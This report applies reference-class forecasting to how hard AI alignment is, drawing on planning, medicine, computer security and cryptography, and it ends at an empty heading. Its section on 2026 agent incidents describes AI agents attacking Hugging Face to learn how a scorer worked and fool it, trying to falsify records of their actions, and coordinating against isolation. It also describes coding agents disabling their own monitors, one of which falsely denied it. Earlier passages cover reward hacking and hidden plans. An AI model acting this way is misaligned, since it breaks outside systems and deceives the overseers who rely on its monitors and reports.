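# Judging how hard AI alignment is from the record of other fields

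## What is being estimated and how a reference class works

AI alignment is the problem of getting an AI system to pursue what its developers intend, including when the system is capable enough to do great harm. Some researchers expect ordinary engineering to solve it, while others expect every attempt in the time available to fail. Nobody has yet aligned a system that is far more capable than its makers, so people on all sides argue from other fields, such as secure software, rockets, drugs, steam boilers, firms, living bodies, and open problems in mathematics. Psychologists and planners have studied this kind of argument since the 1970s and know a fair amount about how it goes wrong.

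The problem arises because developers train a modern language model instead of writing out its behaviour line by line. The model produces outputs, a scoring procedure (the reward) rates them, and training shifts the model towards whatever scored well. Outputs can score well without being what the developers wanted, and OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a mild case. The company offered ChatGPT users a "Nerdy" personality and trained for it with a reward meant to encourage playful language. In 76.2% of the datasets the company audited, that reward tended to give higher scores to answers mentioning goblins or gremlins than to answers to the same problems without them. The Nerdy personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins. The habit also spread to conversations in which nobody had chosen the personality. OpenAI removed the reward,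 but its next model, GPT-5.5, was already in training, so the company had to add an instruction to curb mentions of goblins.

The goblins were harmless, but the worry is that the same gap could open in a system able to do real damage, over something harder to spot than an odd word. Good behaviour also does not show what a model is aiming for. On its alignment blog, OpenAI describes an experiment in which researchers make a model believe that its grader prefers a certain coding style. If the model then adopts the style, it may be after the grade, or it may have inferred that the user likes the style too. To distinguish these, the researchers set the grader's preference against the user's or the developer's, so that the model cannot satisfy both.

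Some writers use "alignment" more broadly. Arbital's *Difficulty of AI alignment*, an entry in an online reference work, describes alignment as creating AI systems "such that running them is a good idea", which includes the question of what developers ought to want. The narrower sense suits comparisons with other fields better, because rocket engineers and drug makers also have to make something that does what they intended.

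### The inside view and the outside view

In the 1970s the psychologist Daniel Kahneman assembled a team to write a high-school textbook on judgment and decision making for the Israeli Ministry of Education. Kahneman recalls in *Beware the 'inside view'* that after about a year of Friday-afternoon meetings, he asked everyone to write down how long the rest would take. The guesses clustered around two years. He then asked Seymour Fox, the team's expert on curricula, how other teams had fared from the same stage. Fox said that about 40% had never finished, and that he could think of none that had finished in less than seven years or taken more than ten. He also rated their own team slightly below average. Fox had known all this when he wrote down his own optimistic guess, but he hadn't connected it to their project. The team carried on and finished eight years later, and the ministry never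 used the book.

The guess of two years was an inside view, an estimate the team made from the details of its own case: chapters planned, chapters written, and time per chapter. Fox's answer gave the outside view, an estimate based on what happened in similar cases. Those cases form a reference class, and the frequency of an outcome within the class (here, 40% never finishing) is that outcome's base rate. Kahneman calls the outside view's accuracy here a fluke. He claims only that a well-chosen class shows roughly where the answer lies, and sometimes shows that the inside view is far from it.

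Kahneman and Tversky (1977), in *Intuitive Prediction*, gave the name "planning fallacy" to the habit of underestimating time or cost despite long experience of earlier plans that slipped. Part of their explanation is arithmetical. A building goes up on time only if there is no strike, no late delivery, no freak weather and so on. Each mishap is unlikely, but the chance of at least one may be large, and people's intuitions do not add up the chances properly. The outside view gets round this because nobody needs to foresee which mishap will occur. Their procedure runs as follows:

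1. Choose a reference class, made up of cases that resemble the one at hand and whose outcomes are on record or open to a reasonable estimate.
2. Work out how outcomes vary within the class, at least the average and the spread.
3. Make an intuitive estimate from the details of the case itself.
4. Judge how well estimates of that sort predict outcomes, as a correlation ρ between 0 (useless) and 1 (perfect).
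5. Move the intuitive estimate towards the class average, keeping only the fraction ρ of the distance between them.

In their example, a publisher expects a book to sell 12,000 copies when books of its kind average 4,000. He thinks that, given two manuscripts, he could pick the better seller 80% of the time. Doubling that proportion and subtracting one gives 0.6, a crude estimate of ρ, so the corrected forecast is 4,000 + 0.6 × (12,000 − 4,000) = 8,800 copies. If he had no predictive skill, he should forecast 4,000 copies for every book.

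The same reasoning applies to the range around a forecast. Under standard statistical assumptions, the range for a single case is √(1 − ρ²) times as wide as the range for the class. With a correlation of 0.4, detailed knowledge of the case therefore narrows the range by only 8%. No forecaster has a track record of predicting how hard it is to align very capable systems, so a high ρ is hard to justify for anyone's inside view. The class should therefore strongly influence the estimate, if the class is a good one.

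That proviso is important. Kahneman and Tversky regarded some forecasts, such as the date of a cure for leukemia, as "essentially unique", with little or no relevant record to draw on. They also warned that nobody had systematically evaluated their procedure.

### What planners do with it

The method had its first practical use in transport. Flyvbjerg (2006), in *From Nobel Prize to Project Management*, reports average cost overruns of 44.7% for rail, 33.8% for bridges and tunnels and 20.4% for roads, with no improvement over 70 years of data. His procedure is to choose a reference class, establish its distribution of outcomes and place the new project within that distribution. The class for British roads held 172 completed projects, and 80% of them overran by no more than 32%. A planner who initially budgets £100 million for a motorway should therefore ask for £132 million to have an 80%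 chance of staying within the final budget, or £115 million for a 50% chance.

Consultants applied these figures to a proposed Edinburgh tram line in October 2004. The promoters had added 25% to their base cost of £255 million for contingencies and optimism, making a total of about £320 million. Based on the rail record, the addition at the 80% level should have been 57%, making a total of £400 million.

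The method would have allowed the promoters to argue that their project was safer than most. According to the *Report for the Edinburgh Tram Inquiry* (2018), the final step of a forecast is to consider whether the project is more or less risky than its class. An unbiased inside view should either agree with the outside view or come with very strong evidence for the difference. Flyvbjerg likewise requires managers who want to add less to their cost estimates to show evidence that they estimate costs significantly better than their predecessors did. Wherever alignment differs from a field in the comparison, the base rate needs a correction, and whoever proposes it should justify its direction and rough size.

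Flyvbjerg concedes that precedents are hard to find for unfamiliar technologies, and that a forecast from precedent may miss an outcome more extreme than any on record. Both weaknesses apply directly to alignment. Planners of fusion power already face the first, since no fleet of fusion plants exists to compare with. The *Extension of the fusion power plant costing standard* (2026) describes how they assemble a mixed reference class from fission plants, large scientific facilities, space missions and transport projects. It is an open question whether the risks of a railway carry over to a fusion reactor, but the planners have no other empirical way to correct their cost estimates. Anyone estimating the difficulty of alignment is in much the same position, but also lacks an agreed budget to correct.

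### Four things that "difficulty" can mean

Two people can agree on every fact about a field and still disagree about whether it was hard, because they have different quantities in mind. Arbital separates several kinds of difficulty, among them problems that need added effort, problems that need a long run of work in sequence, and problems where a feasible amount of effort still leaves a worrying chance of a hidden flaw. For comparisons between fields, four quantities cover most of what people argue about:

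- Total effort: the people, money and computation that the work takes.
- Calendar time: how long it takes from start to finish. Extra staff may not shorten it if each step depends on the one before.
- The chance that the first critical try succeeds, where a first critical try is the first attempt whose failure would prevent any further attempt.
- The residual failure rate: how often a mature, tested system still fails.

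Kahneman's textbook took little work but a long time to finish. A small team met once a week and had a modest amount of writing to do. The book still took eight more years, because divorces, illnesses and trouble with bureaucracies caused long stretches with little or no progress. Doubling the budget would probably have done little to prevent interruptions like the divorces. It would be a mistake to cite the project as evidence that textbooks take enormous labour, or to infer from its light workload that the next one could be ready in a year.

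Which of these quantities matters most depends on the decision. A laboratory racing a competitor cares about calendar time, since an aligned system that arrives two years after an unaligned one may be too late. If a single failure would be final, the odds of success on the first critical try matter more than the cost. Scales with one label per level, such as the one by Chris Olah of Anthropic that runs from trivial to impossible, combine all these quantities into a single judgment.

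Even for a single quantity, the choice of statistic can reverse a ranking. Flyvbjerg, Budzier and Christodoulou (2026), in *Towards a Theory of Modular Natives*, compared 11,011 projects of 23 types. IT projects had a higher average overrun than aerospace projects (73% against 60%), but only 18% of IT projects overran by more than half, against 42% in aerospace. The IT average is high because a minority of projects have huge overruns. The average may be enough for someone running hundreds of projects, but someone with a single project that must not fail needs to look at the extremes.

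Cost overruns are also limited as evidence about difficulty because they measure the error in a plan. A simple job with far too small a budget overruns badly, while a very hard one with a realistic budget does not overrun at all. Kahneman and Tversky recommended comparing overruns because dissimilar projects share the causes of unrealistic planning even when their absolute costs have nothing in common. A record of overruns can therefore correct an existing estimate of the effort that alignment needs, but it cannot supply one.

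### Which class?

The reference class problem is that every case belongs to many classes, and these have different base rates. In the British transport figures, for example, guided buses on wheels count as roads and have 32% added to their estimated cost at the 80% level, while guided buses on tracks count as rail and have 57% added. A £100 million scheme would be budgeted at £132 million or £157 million, depending on whether the planner thinks its resemblance to a road or to a railway matters more.

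Philosophers used to treat the reference class problem as a defect only of the theory that identifies probabilities with frequencies. Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that it affects every account of probability informative enough to guide action. He thinks part of the problem goes away once we accept that a probability is always relative to some condition. A scheme can have one chance of overrun given that it is a road and another given that it is a railway, and the two do not conflict. Hájek grants that this does not settle which of them the planner should act on.

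Choosing a reference class involves a trade-off between size and similarity. Kahneman and Tversky consider a publisher who could compare a new book with all hardcover novels, with books on the same topic, or with the author's earlier books. The broadest class gives the steadiest statistics but mixes very different things, while the narrowest may hold too few cases to show the range of what can happen. *Distributional Reference Class Forecasting of Corporate Sales Growth With Multiple Reference Variables* (2024), a paper on predicting company sales, stresses that the right class also always depends on what is being forecast. The same field therefore need not serve for all four quantities, since it might be a good guide to how long alignment will take but a bad guide to how often an aligned system would still fail.

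This freedom is open to abuse, and critics complain that people now call almost any congenial analogy an outside view. One defence is to fix the relevant features before looking at the numbers. Five of them seem to make the most difference to whether a field's record carries over to alignment:

- Does the field face an adversary, meaning anything that searches for the conditions under which a safeguard fails? A flaw that chance would expose once in a million uses may turn up on the first day if something is looking for it. Researchers dispute whether a misaligned model counts as an adversary.
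- Is failure irreversible? Many fields became safe by having accidents and correcting the cause. Their final failure rates give little comfort about a first critical try.
- Do the tests match real use? An engineer can load a bridge with more weight than traffic will ever put on it. Where the conditions that matter appear only after release, good test results are weaker evidence.
- Is there an established theory? With one, engineers can calculate whether a design will work before they build it. Without one they have to find out by trying, and the calendar time becomes much harder to predict.
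- Is feedback fast? Kahneman and Tversky report that when people give a range they are 98% sure of, the truth typically falls outside it more than 25% of the time, where it should do so 2% of the time. Weather forecasters predicting the next day's temperature get the proportion about right, which the two psychologists put down to repetition and to learning the outcome after every forecast.

A field that differs from alignment on one of these may still be useful, because we can often tell in which direction the difference biases the estimate. For example, if a field had no adversary and alignment has one, alignment's residual failure rate is probably higher than the field's.

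### What a clean record proves

Many arguments about safety rest on a run of trials without a failure. Under the rule of three, if n independent trials produce no failures, one can be 95% confident that the failure rate is no higher than about 3/n.

If each trial fails with probability p, the chance of n clean trials in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper bound is the value of p at which that chance is 5%, so at any higher failure rate the clean run would have been less likely than that. Taking logarithms of (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) ≈ −p, so p ≈ 3/n.

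Suppose testers give a model 3,000 independent tasks and it never takes a forbidden action. The bound is 3/3,000, or one in a thousand. If users then give the model a million similar tasks a day, the clean record is compatible with as many as 1,000 forbidden actions daily. The testers would need three million clean trials to lower the bound to one in a million. The approximation is poor for small numbers of trials. The exact formula puts the bound on a rocket's failure rate at 26% after ten successful launches and no failures, and at 95% after a single successful launch.

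Medicine has relied on the rule for decades. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* credits the rule to a 1983 paper by the statistician Hanley and urges surgeons to apply it before they call a technique safe because they have seen no complications. Drug regulators require it for harms that did not appear in trials, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, which also points out that the rule can make an unobserved harm look more frequent than it is. The rule gives only an upper limit of 3/n, and the true rate may be far lower, or zero.

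The ceiling depends on the quality of the trials. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thorough the search for harm was, and how many patients the researchers followed and for how long. The same questions apply to a model under test. If the testers cannot recognise a forbidden action, they will record it as a clean trial. Three thousand rewordings of one task also provide far less evidence than 3,000 independent trials. If a model can tell a test from real use, even a perfect record in testing may put no ceiling on how often it takes forbidden actions after release.

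## Whether alignment has an adversary

A clean test record puts an upper bound on a system's failure rate only under conditions like those tested. Anything that searches for ways to make the system fail will soon take it outside those conditions. Whether alignment has to withstand such a search therefore matters more than any other feature in choosing which fields to compare it with.

### One fault in a million

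Suppose 20 yes-or-no features describe every input a system can receive, and exactly one of the 2²⁰ (about a million) possible combinations makes the system fail. If inputs arrive at random, the chance of at least one failure is about 0.1% over a thousand uses and 61% over a million.

Now suppose someone looks for the bad combination. If they learn only whether each attempt made the system fail, they must try the combinations one by one, which takes about half a million attempts on average and is only twice as fast as chance. If they can also tell whether they are getting closer, they can change one feature at a time, keep the changes that help, and find the combination in about 20 attempts, after which they can make the system fail whenever they like.

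Partial repairs also help less against a searcher than against random failures. If a system has 100 such faults and its engineers remove 99 of them, random failures fall by 99%, but a searcher with good feedback can still find and use the fault that remains.

If it is unclear whether a search for failures is under way, even a small probability of one can account for most of the risk. Suppose that, on a single critical occasion, there is a 99% probability that failure can come only from chance, at one in a million, and a 1% probability of a search that is certain to succeed. The overall chance of failure is 0.99 × 0.000001 + 0.01 × 1, or about 1%. That is about ten thousand times the figure for chance alone, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a search.

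### Four sources of pressure

People who argue about adversaries in alignment often have different things in mind. At least four sources of pressure can push a system towards its faults, and they call for different reference classes:

- Chance: wear, accidents and ordinary users' odd requests hit faults about as often as the faults occur. Steam boilers, drugs and near-defect-free software are reasonable comparisons, and their failure rates carry over fairly directly.
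- Outside attackers: people write inputs meant to make a model misbehave, such as jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round its training. The matching records are those of computer security and cryptography, with their counts of vulnerabilities and broken ciphers.
- A training process that finds gaps in its reward: OpenAI's goblins came about this way, without any intent to cause harm. Firms that pay staff by a measurable target have a similar problem, and so do bodies, where selection can favour cells that multiply at the body's expense.
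- A trained model that itself works against oversight: such a model could learn about the safeguards and plan around them. The closest comparisons are human agents who defect, such as embezzlers and spies, and the part of security that deals with insiders.

In practice, these sources of failure differ most in whether and when they adapt to a repair. Chance does not adapt. Training can produce ways around the repair only if it continues with the repair in place. Attackers can adapt whenever they choose, and so could a model that worked against oversight.

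### Optimisation as an attacker

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argues that alignment resembles computer security even when nobody is attacking the system. His 2017 MIRI dialogue, *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia*, gives an extreme example of a rare fault. A one-kilobyte input can take about 10²⁴⁰⁰ forms. If 10¹⁰⁰ of them cause misbehaviour, testing a billion random inputs a second would not find one before the end of the universe, but an intelligent attacker who understands the system might.

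Any process that selects strongly for particular outcomes can drive a system into states its designers never imagined, whether or not anyone intends harm. A character in Yudkowsky's dialogue says, "What matters isn't so much the “adversary” part as the optimization part." Yudkowsky expects a powerful AI's search for ways to reach its goals to strain a design in the same way.

His remedy is to remove the weak point instead of guarding it. A programmer worried that someone will steal a password file might encrypt the file and hide the key, then encrypt that key and hide another. But the computer can still recover the passwords, so an attacker may be able to make it do so. A better design stores only a one-way hash of each password, a scrambled form that the computer can check a typed password against but cannot feasibly reverse.

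Yudkowsky's rule for AI is that a system should never run a search that would hurt its developers if the search succeeded. If a system looks for ways around its operators, the design has already failed, even if the system finds none. Developers' safety likewise should not depend on a guess about how fast a system could improve itself. They can have it stop after a set amount of improvement until a person has checked the result.

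The point about search is sound, but training tests a design somewhat differently from a burglar. A burglar is trying to break in, while training finds a fault only if exploiting it raises the score. A grader that is easy to fool creates many such faults. Other faults may be no more common than chance would make them.

The remedy is also hard to apply. A programmer who hashes passwords can check that the system does not store the passwords themselves, but alignment so far has no accepted equivalent of hashing. Developers cannot yet reliably check that a trained model does not search for ways around its operators, because they cannot tell how it will behave by examining the finished model.

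### Pope's objection

Quintin Pope, an alignment researcher who put the chance of doom at around 5%, published a long critique of Yudkowsky's views in 2023. He saw no reason to expect intuitions from computer security to predict how hard alignment is, since most fields manage without them. His most pointed example was child-rearing, the one case where people regularly shape the values of an intelligent being. Most people would think it a terrible idea to write a parenting manual on how to guarantee that children have exactly the intended goals.

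Many fields manage without a security mindset, but this is weak evidence that alignment can. Most of them can because they mainly face chance rather than an adversary, and whether the same is true of alignment is disputed. Child-rearing is a more serious comparison, although it has its own problems.

Pope also argued that machine learning does not behave like brittle code. Swapping a rocket's fuel tank for one of its fins, or reordering the steps of a cryptographic protocol, usually causes failure. Neural networks survive surprisingly large changes of this kind and tend to improve when developers enlarge them. However, nobody chose these changes for the damage they could do. Pope himself observed that ChatGPT kept to OpenAI's limits in the vast majority of ordinary conversations but quickly failed when a clever prompter searched for ways around them.

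Pope's point about repairs is more persuasive. A security measure that blocks 99% of new attacks will soon block almost none, because attackers adapt to it. Pope argued that a training method with a 99% chance of producing an AI with good values does not have this problem. Gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a model's internal numbers (its weights) to improve its score, does not adapt to defeat the method. Users who write jailbreaks are adversaries, but Pope thought ChatGPT was not trying to jailbreak itself.

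Pope seems right about gradient descent, but how reassuring a 99% success rate is depends on how much harm a failure would do. Developers who used the method on 100 separate systems would have a 63% chance of producing at least one with bad values, and Pope accepted that a sufficiently catastrophic failure would itself create an adversary. The success rate could also fall if developers trained against their own checks. Penalising a model each time a detector catches it misbehaving may remove the misbehaviour, or it may favour forms of it that the detector misses. In the second case, the detector would become less reliable, much as a security measure does.

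Pope answered that if training does not produce a hostile intelligence, nobody needs an airtight defence against one. He acknowledged that Yudkowsky also wants to avoid producing one but thinks this is much harder to do.

### "AI is easy to control"

Later in 2023, Pope and Nora Belrose made a broader case in the essay "AI is easy to control", which put the risk of human extinction from AI at 1%. Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of AI that would learn the way brains do, replied in *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose* (2023).

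Pope and Belrose start from the premise that developers have far more control over an AI than parents have over a child. Developers can inspect and change every weight, choose every input the model receives, and rerun an experiment from the same starting point. Parents have only rewards, punishments and role models, and most children still turn out reasonably well.

Byrnes agrees that developers can inspect and adjust all the weights, but explaining what the weights do is harder. A satisfying explanation of why a language model reliably answers "apple" rather than "banana" might take decades of work, whereas aircraft designers could probably explain a plane's odd tilt fairly quickly. *Quick takes on “AI is easy to control”* similarly treats access to the weights as a reason for hope, but one undermined by the slow pace of research into understanding them. Access helps most with faults that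 people have already noticed, since developers can then train the behaviour away, and less with faults that nobody knows to look for.

Byrnes thinks Pope and Belrose give upbringing too much credit for how children turn out. Evolution gave people innate drives to fit in and to imitate role models, and nobody knows how to write those drives down for a machine. To him, praising parents for producing kind adults sounds almost as absurd as praising them for producing adults with four-chambered hearts. *Some quick thoughts on “AI is easy to control”* adds that children are already wired to want things similar to what their parents want. If this is right, the success rate of child-rearing is too optimistic a base rate for alignment. Models get a partial substitute for this wiring from the human writing they learn from, though a model can reproduce what people write without acquiring their goals.

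Pope and Belrose argue that if an AI were secretly planning to kill its makers, gradient descent would tend to dismantle the plan, because the circuits behind it could be doing more to improve the AI's training score. This premise bears most directly on whether alignment has an adversary. Byrnes replies that a person can keep a secret desire for years without the brain overwriting it. He suspects that brains edit desires by a cruder method than gradient descent, so his example does not refute the claim for language models. The example matters more for systems that learn as brains do and change their own weights as they think, which would also make experiments hard to repeat. Byrnes expects the most powerful future AI to work this way. Belrose thinks the argument about gradient descent applies beyond language models, wherever developers align an AI by optimising its internals directly.

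Even for language models, the claim depends on the plan wasting resources during training. Gradient descent weakens a circuit only if weakening it improves the score. A plan that used very few resources might survive for a long time, and training would strengthen one that increased reward.

The 1% figure also covers more than technical difficulty. Byrnes would remain pessimistic even if an easy method of control existed, because he expects that some people would not use it and would build AIs that pursue goals ruthlessly.

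### What AI agents did in 2026

By 2026, companies were giving long tasks to AI agents, models that use software tools with little supervision. Some of these agents took actions that no one had authorised. In July, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Other companies have since reported similar incidents, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026).

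In August, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, published its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). It reports that about 1,200 agents had made contact with one another, although OpenAI had intended to keep them apart, and that about 700 joined the attack.

Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible by mistake, and the group had already worked out how to produce the correct answers without solving them. But they believed an automated scorer would check how they had obtained the answers. METR found that they broke in mainly to learn how the scorer worked so that they could fool it. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never switched on such a check.

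METR looked at 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. Of these, 97 showed an interest in the scorer, and it was the main motive for about 60. About 30 mainly wanted to find solutions or other agents' work. AI systems classified the agents, and the investigators had no time to check the classifications closely.

The agents often acknowledged in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task, but ethical doubts rarely stopped them. They also looked for ways to falsify the records of their actions. In the cases METR saw, their stated purpose was always to trick the scorer. Greenblatt (2026), in a summary with the same title, also reports that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans.

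On this reading, the incident mainly supports the worry about gaps in the reward, because the developers wanted honest attempts at the tasks but the agents acted to get a passing score. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) also lists reward hacking (scoring well by unintended means) among the topics in its explanation of the incident. METR did not investigate how the behaviour arose in training, so the link to the reward is still an inference. After incidents like this one, METR wants independent investigators to examine whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehaviour, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

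With the goblins, the training process found the gap, and the model repeated what had scored well. The July attack differed in an important way, because trained models searched for gaps themselves and changed tactics as they learned more. Pope's remark about ChatGPT may have been fair in 2023, but it doesn't describe these agents.

The incident is weaker evidence that models work against human oversight for its own sake, but that may not be very reassuring. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, points out in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026) that the agents' techniques would also affect records that people read, though she thinks the agents could easily have been much sneakier if they had focused on fooling human investigators. A safeguard that stands between an agent and a high score has to withstand the agent's search for a way around it, whatever the agent's attitude to its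 overseers. The agents' motive more closely resembles that of people responding to incentive schemes in firms, but the record of the security field is a better guide to how well such a safeguard will hold up.

Later evidence is harder to classify. On 20 October, OpenAI disclosed that two of its coding agents had weakened the systems that monitor them for misbehaviour. The Korea Times reports that one agent, which had instructions not to send messages on a workplace chat app, switched off alerts to the security team. The other removed its monitor while copying code from another project, then told the programmer it had not. Another agent had warned it not to disable monitoring even temporarily, according to Mynavi News' *OpenAIのAIエージェントが監視機能を無効化、指示を誤解して警告停止やコード削除* (2026). OpenAI detected both cases on the day they happened.

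The Pulse of NH's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) adds that both agents considered whether to preserve the safeguards but took routine coding instructions as permission to weaken them. OpenAI has not determined whether the agents followed instructions too zealously or tend to evade monitoring. Only the latter would be direct evidence of models working against oversight.

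Comparing rates could help separate the two explanations. An agent that merely copies code too literally should drop a monitor about as often as it drops any other component missing from the original, while an agent that evades monitoring should drop monitors more often. The false denial needs a separate comparison with how often agents misreport mistakes unrelated to oversight. OpenAI says it is developing evaluations for a tendency to evade monitoring.

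## The record of computer security and cryptography

Security specialists keep good records of what happens when someone searches a system for faults. They log flaws in software that millions of people already use, and they publish attacks on new cryptographic designs, sometimes within days. They have also learned to rule out some kinds of flaw altogether. Security looks much harder in some of these records than in others.

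### How long flaws survive

OpenBSD is an operating system whose developers have put security first since the 1990s. In *Milk or Wine* (2006), Ozment and Schechter traced 140 vulnerabilities (flaws that an attacker could use) reported in it over seven and a half years. They used the source code's history to work out when each one had entered the system. Eighty-seven had been there since before that period began, and half of those took at least 2.6 years to find. The true median is probably longer, because this one leaves out flaws that nobody has found yet.

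At the time, experts disagreed about whether finding and fixing security flaws did any good. In *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, Rescorla could not rule out that people keep finding flaws in a given program at a constant rate. Freedom to Tinker (2004), a technology blog, explained that if the supply of flaws never runs down, nobody can improve a product's security after it ships. The blog's rule of thumb was one serious security bug per 3,000 lines of commercial code, so a product with 30 million lines would have about 10,000.

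The OpenBSD data were more hopeful, but the improvement was slow. Ozment and Schechter fitted a model of reliability growth, the fall in failure rate as people find and correct faults. They estimated that the average time between reports of the original flaws rose from about 20 days to about 42, and that 67.6% of those flaws had been found after seven and a half years. This implies that about 40 remained, even though the team was known for removing such flaws.

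In *Does OpenBSD and Firefox’s Security Improve with Time?*, Shi, Zou and colleagues extended the record to 2020 and added the Firefox web browser. Half of OpenBSD's flaws lasted more than 477 days and a tenth lasted more than 7.3 years. For Firefox, the figures were 308 days and 4.2 years. These figures may underestimate how long the flaws lasted, because the researchers dated each flaw from the latest change to the affected code. Both programs had fewer known flaws per line as they aged, but newly written code was not clearly safer than before.

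Neither study could measure how hard people were looking for vulnerabilities. Ozment and Schechter point out that vulnerability reports do not record how many people examined the code, for how long, or with what skill. A falling rate of reports may therefore show only that one generation of searchers is running out of vulnerabilities it can find, and a better searcher could examine the same code and make the rate rise again.

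### What AI searches found in 2026

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and made it available only to selected organisations. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD that let an attacker crash machines remotely. OpenBSD had added the affected feature in 1998, so the flaw went unreported for nearly all of Ozment and Schechter's study period and for another 20 years. The search of OpenBSD took about a thousand runs, cost under $20,000 and produced several dozen other findings.

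The model also found a 17-year-old flaw in FreeBSD, another operating system, that let outsiders take complete control of a machine, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s new AI model finds and exploits zero-days across every major OS*. A third flaw, in the widely used video library FFmpeg, was 16 years old. Automated tests had run the faulty line five million times without catching it, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026).

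If those runs had been random samples of ordinary video, the rule of three would have given an upper bound on the failure rate of about one in 1.7 million. But the fault appears only in a video that nobody would produce by accident, and an attacker can make one deliberately. However, Carlini and colleagues think it would be hard to turn this flaw into a working attack.

Anthropic also claims to have found thousands more flaws of high or critical severity, but outsiders could not check the total, because fewer than 1% of the flaws had been completely fixed at the time and Anthropic withheld the details of the others. Professional contractors had checked 198 of the reports by hand. They agreed exactly with the model's severity rating for 89% of these and came within one level for 98%. However, Anthropic sends its human checkers the flaws that look most severe, so the 198 may not represent the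 rest. The count is smaller but better supported for Firefox, where an earlier Anthropic model had reported 112 bugs, all of them real by the company's account.

Even if the true count is in the hundreds rather than the thousands, some of the most closely examined programs still had serious flaws after decades of review, and finding them had become easy. A residual failure rate measured against one generation of attackers may not hold for the next. Likewise, an AI safeguard tested against this year's models may fail more often against next year's.

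### Half of new designs fail

Most software flaws are mistakes in implementing a design. Cryptographers also record how often the design itself is wrong, even when the designers are specialists who know that other specialists will attack it.

In 2017, the US standards agency NIST published 69 encryption and signature schemes meant to withstand quantum computers. Researchers had attacked eight of them by the end of that year, according to Bernstein and Lange (2020), in *Crypto horror stories*. Bernstein (2023), in *Quantifying risks in cryptographic selection processes*, later counted the failures. He called a scheme broken if published attacks on its smallest version were clearly cheaper than searching for the key of AES-128, a standard cipher. He counted doubtful cases as unbroken, and warned that the true failure rates could be much higher. A short post by Bernstein (2023) gives the percentages:

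| Group | Schemes | Broken by late 2023 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All first-round submissions | 69 | 33 | 48% |
| Unbroken at the end of the first round | 48 | 12 | 25% |
| Chosen by NIST for the second round | 28 | 10 | 36% |

The failures varied in severity. Researchers could forge signatures for a scheme called WalnutDSA in under a second. Another scheme, EMBLEM, fell short of the required strength by a factor of about 128, but attacking it would still take far more computation than anyone can carry out. Several schemes shared a weakness, so the failures were not independent, and the 12 that came after the first round resulted from only seven lines of attack.

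The schemes NIST chose have been broken at a higher rate than the 20 it passed over that were unbroken at the time, of which only 2 have been broken since. Researchers probably spent more effort trying to break schemes that were heading for standardisation. If so, the schemes that got less attention look safer than they are.

Schemes were most likely to be broken early. Attacks broke about 30% of them in the first round, which lasted roughly a year, and a quarter of the survivors in the almost five years after that, or about 6% a year. Surviving a year of public attack is therefore good evidence that a scheme is strong, but some schemes are broken much later.

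One of these was SIKE, a method for two parties to agree on a secret key. It had survived since 2017 when NIST selected it for the contest's fourth round in 2022. A few weeks later, Castryck and Decru published an attack, and Maino and Martindale independently found another. Castryck and Decru's attack took about ten minutes on a single processor core to break the version of SIKE meant to be as secure as AES-128. Researchers later recovered a secret from a larger version in 11 seconds, so longer keys did not fix the problem. For almost five years, nothing in SIKE's public record had distinguished it from a sound design.

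HAWK, a signature scheme by a team that included researchers at Leiden University, had a milder failure in July 2026. It had passed two rounds of expert review in a later NIST contest. According to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), Claude Mythos Preview found a better attack in 60 hours, at a cost of about $100,000. The attack reduced the expected work of breaking HAWK's smallest version from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million.

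Larger versions of HAWK remained impractical to attack, but it would have needed keys twice as long to be as secure as its designers had intended, and its shorter keys were part of its appeal. The Hacker News (2026) reports that the team confirmed the attack and withdrew HAWK from the contest the day after Anthropic's announcement.

### Why AES has lasted

AES came out of an earlier NIST contest with 15 entries. Researchers broke about a third of those within a year, much as they did with the first-round schemes of 2017. NIST adopted AES in 2001, and nobody has publicly broken the full cipher since.

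Nobody can prove outright that a cipher like AES is secure. The evidence for its security is that people who would have made their names by breaking it have tried and failed. The designers publish everything except the keys, so attackers can work on the cipher for as long as they like and try each new technique on it. Bernstein (2024) can think of many more failures among algorithms chosen without competitions than among those chosen through them, although he found surprisingly little systematic research on the question.

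Researchers can also tell roughly how close they are to breaking a cipher. AES-128 scrambles a message in 10 rounds, and they practise on versions with fewer. In 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made the best attacks on the seven-round version 200 to 800 times faster, according to Anthropic. The attack is still impractical, because the target would have to encrypt 2¹⁰⁵ messages chosen by the attacker. If someone were to break eight rounds and then nine, users would have some warning before the full cipher was broken.

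Alignment researchers would benefit from a similar warning. They can try their methods on smaller models first, but nobody has shown how to convert a result on a small model into a safety margin for a large one.

### Flaws that a language can rule out

Some flaws can be avoided without years of attack. The programming languages C and C++ let a program read or write memory that it should not touch. Shi and colleagues attribute the memory errors common to OpenBSD and Firefox to these languages. A memory-safe language such as Rust prevents most of these errors, so even a skilled searcher would find few. Google began writing much of Android's new code in such languages, and memory errors have since become a much smaller share of Android's vulnerabilities.

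A program written in a memory-safe language can still have memory flaws. Carlini and colleagues report one in such a program, which keeps cloud customers' systems apart. Programs that do this have to bypass the language's checks in places to control the hardware, and the flaw was in one of those places. Still, reviewers who know where the checks are off have far less code to search for memory flaws.

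Language designers could rule out memory errors because they could define an illegal memory access exactly. Alignment has no such definition, so the success of memory-safe languages shows what a good solution would look like but gives little idea of how long it would take to find one.

### Yudkowsky's odds

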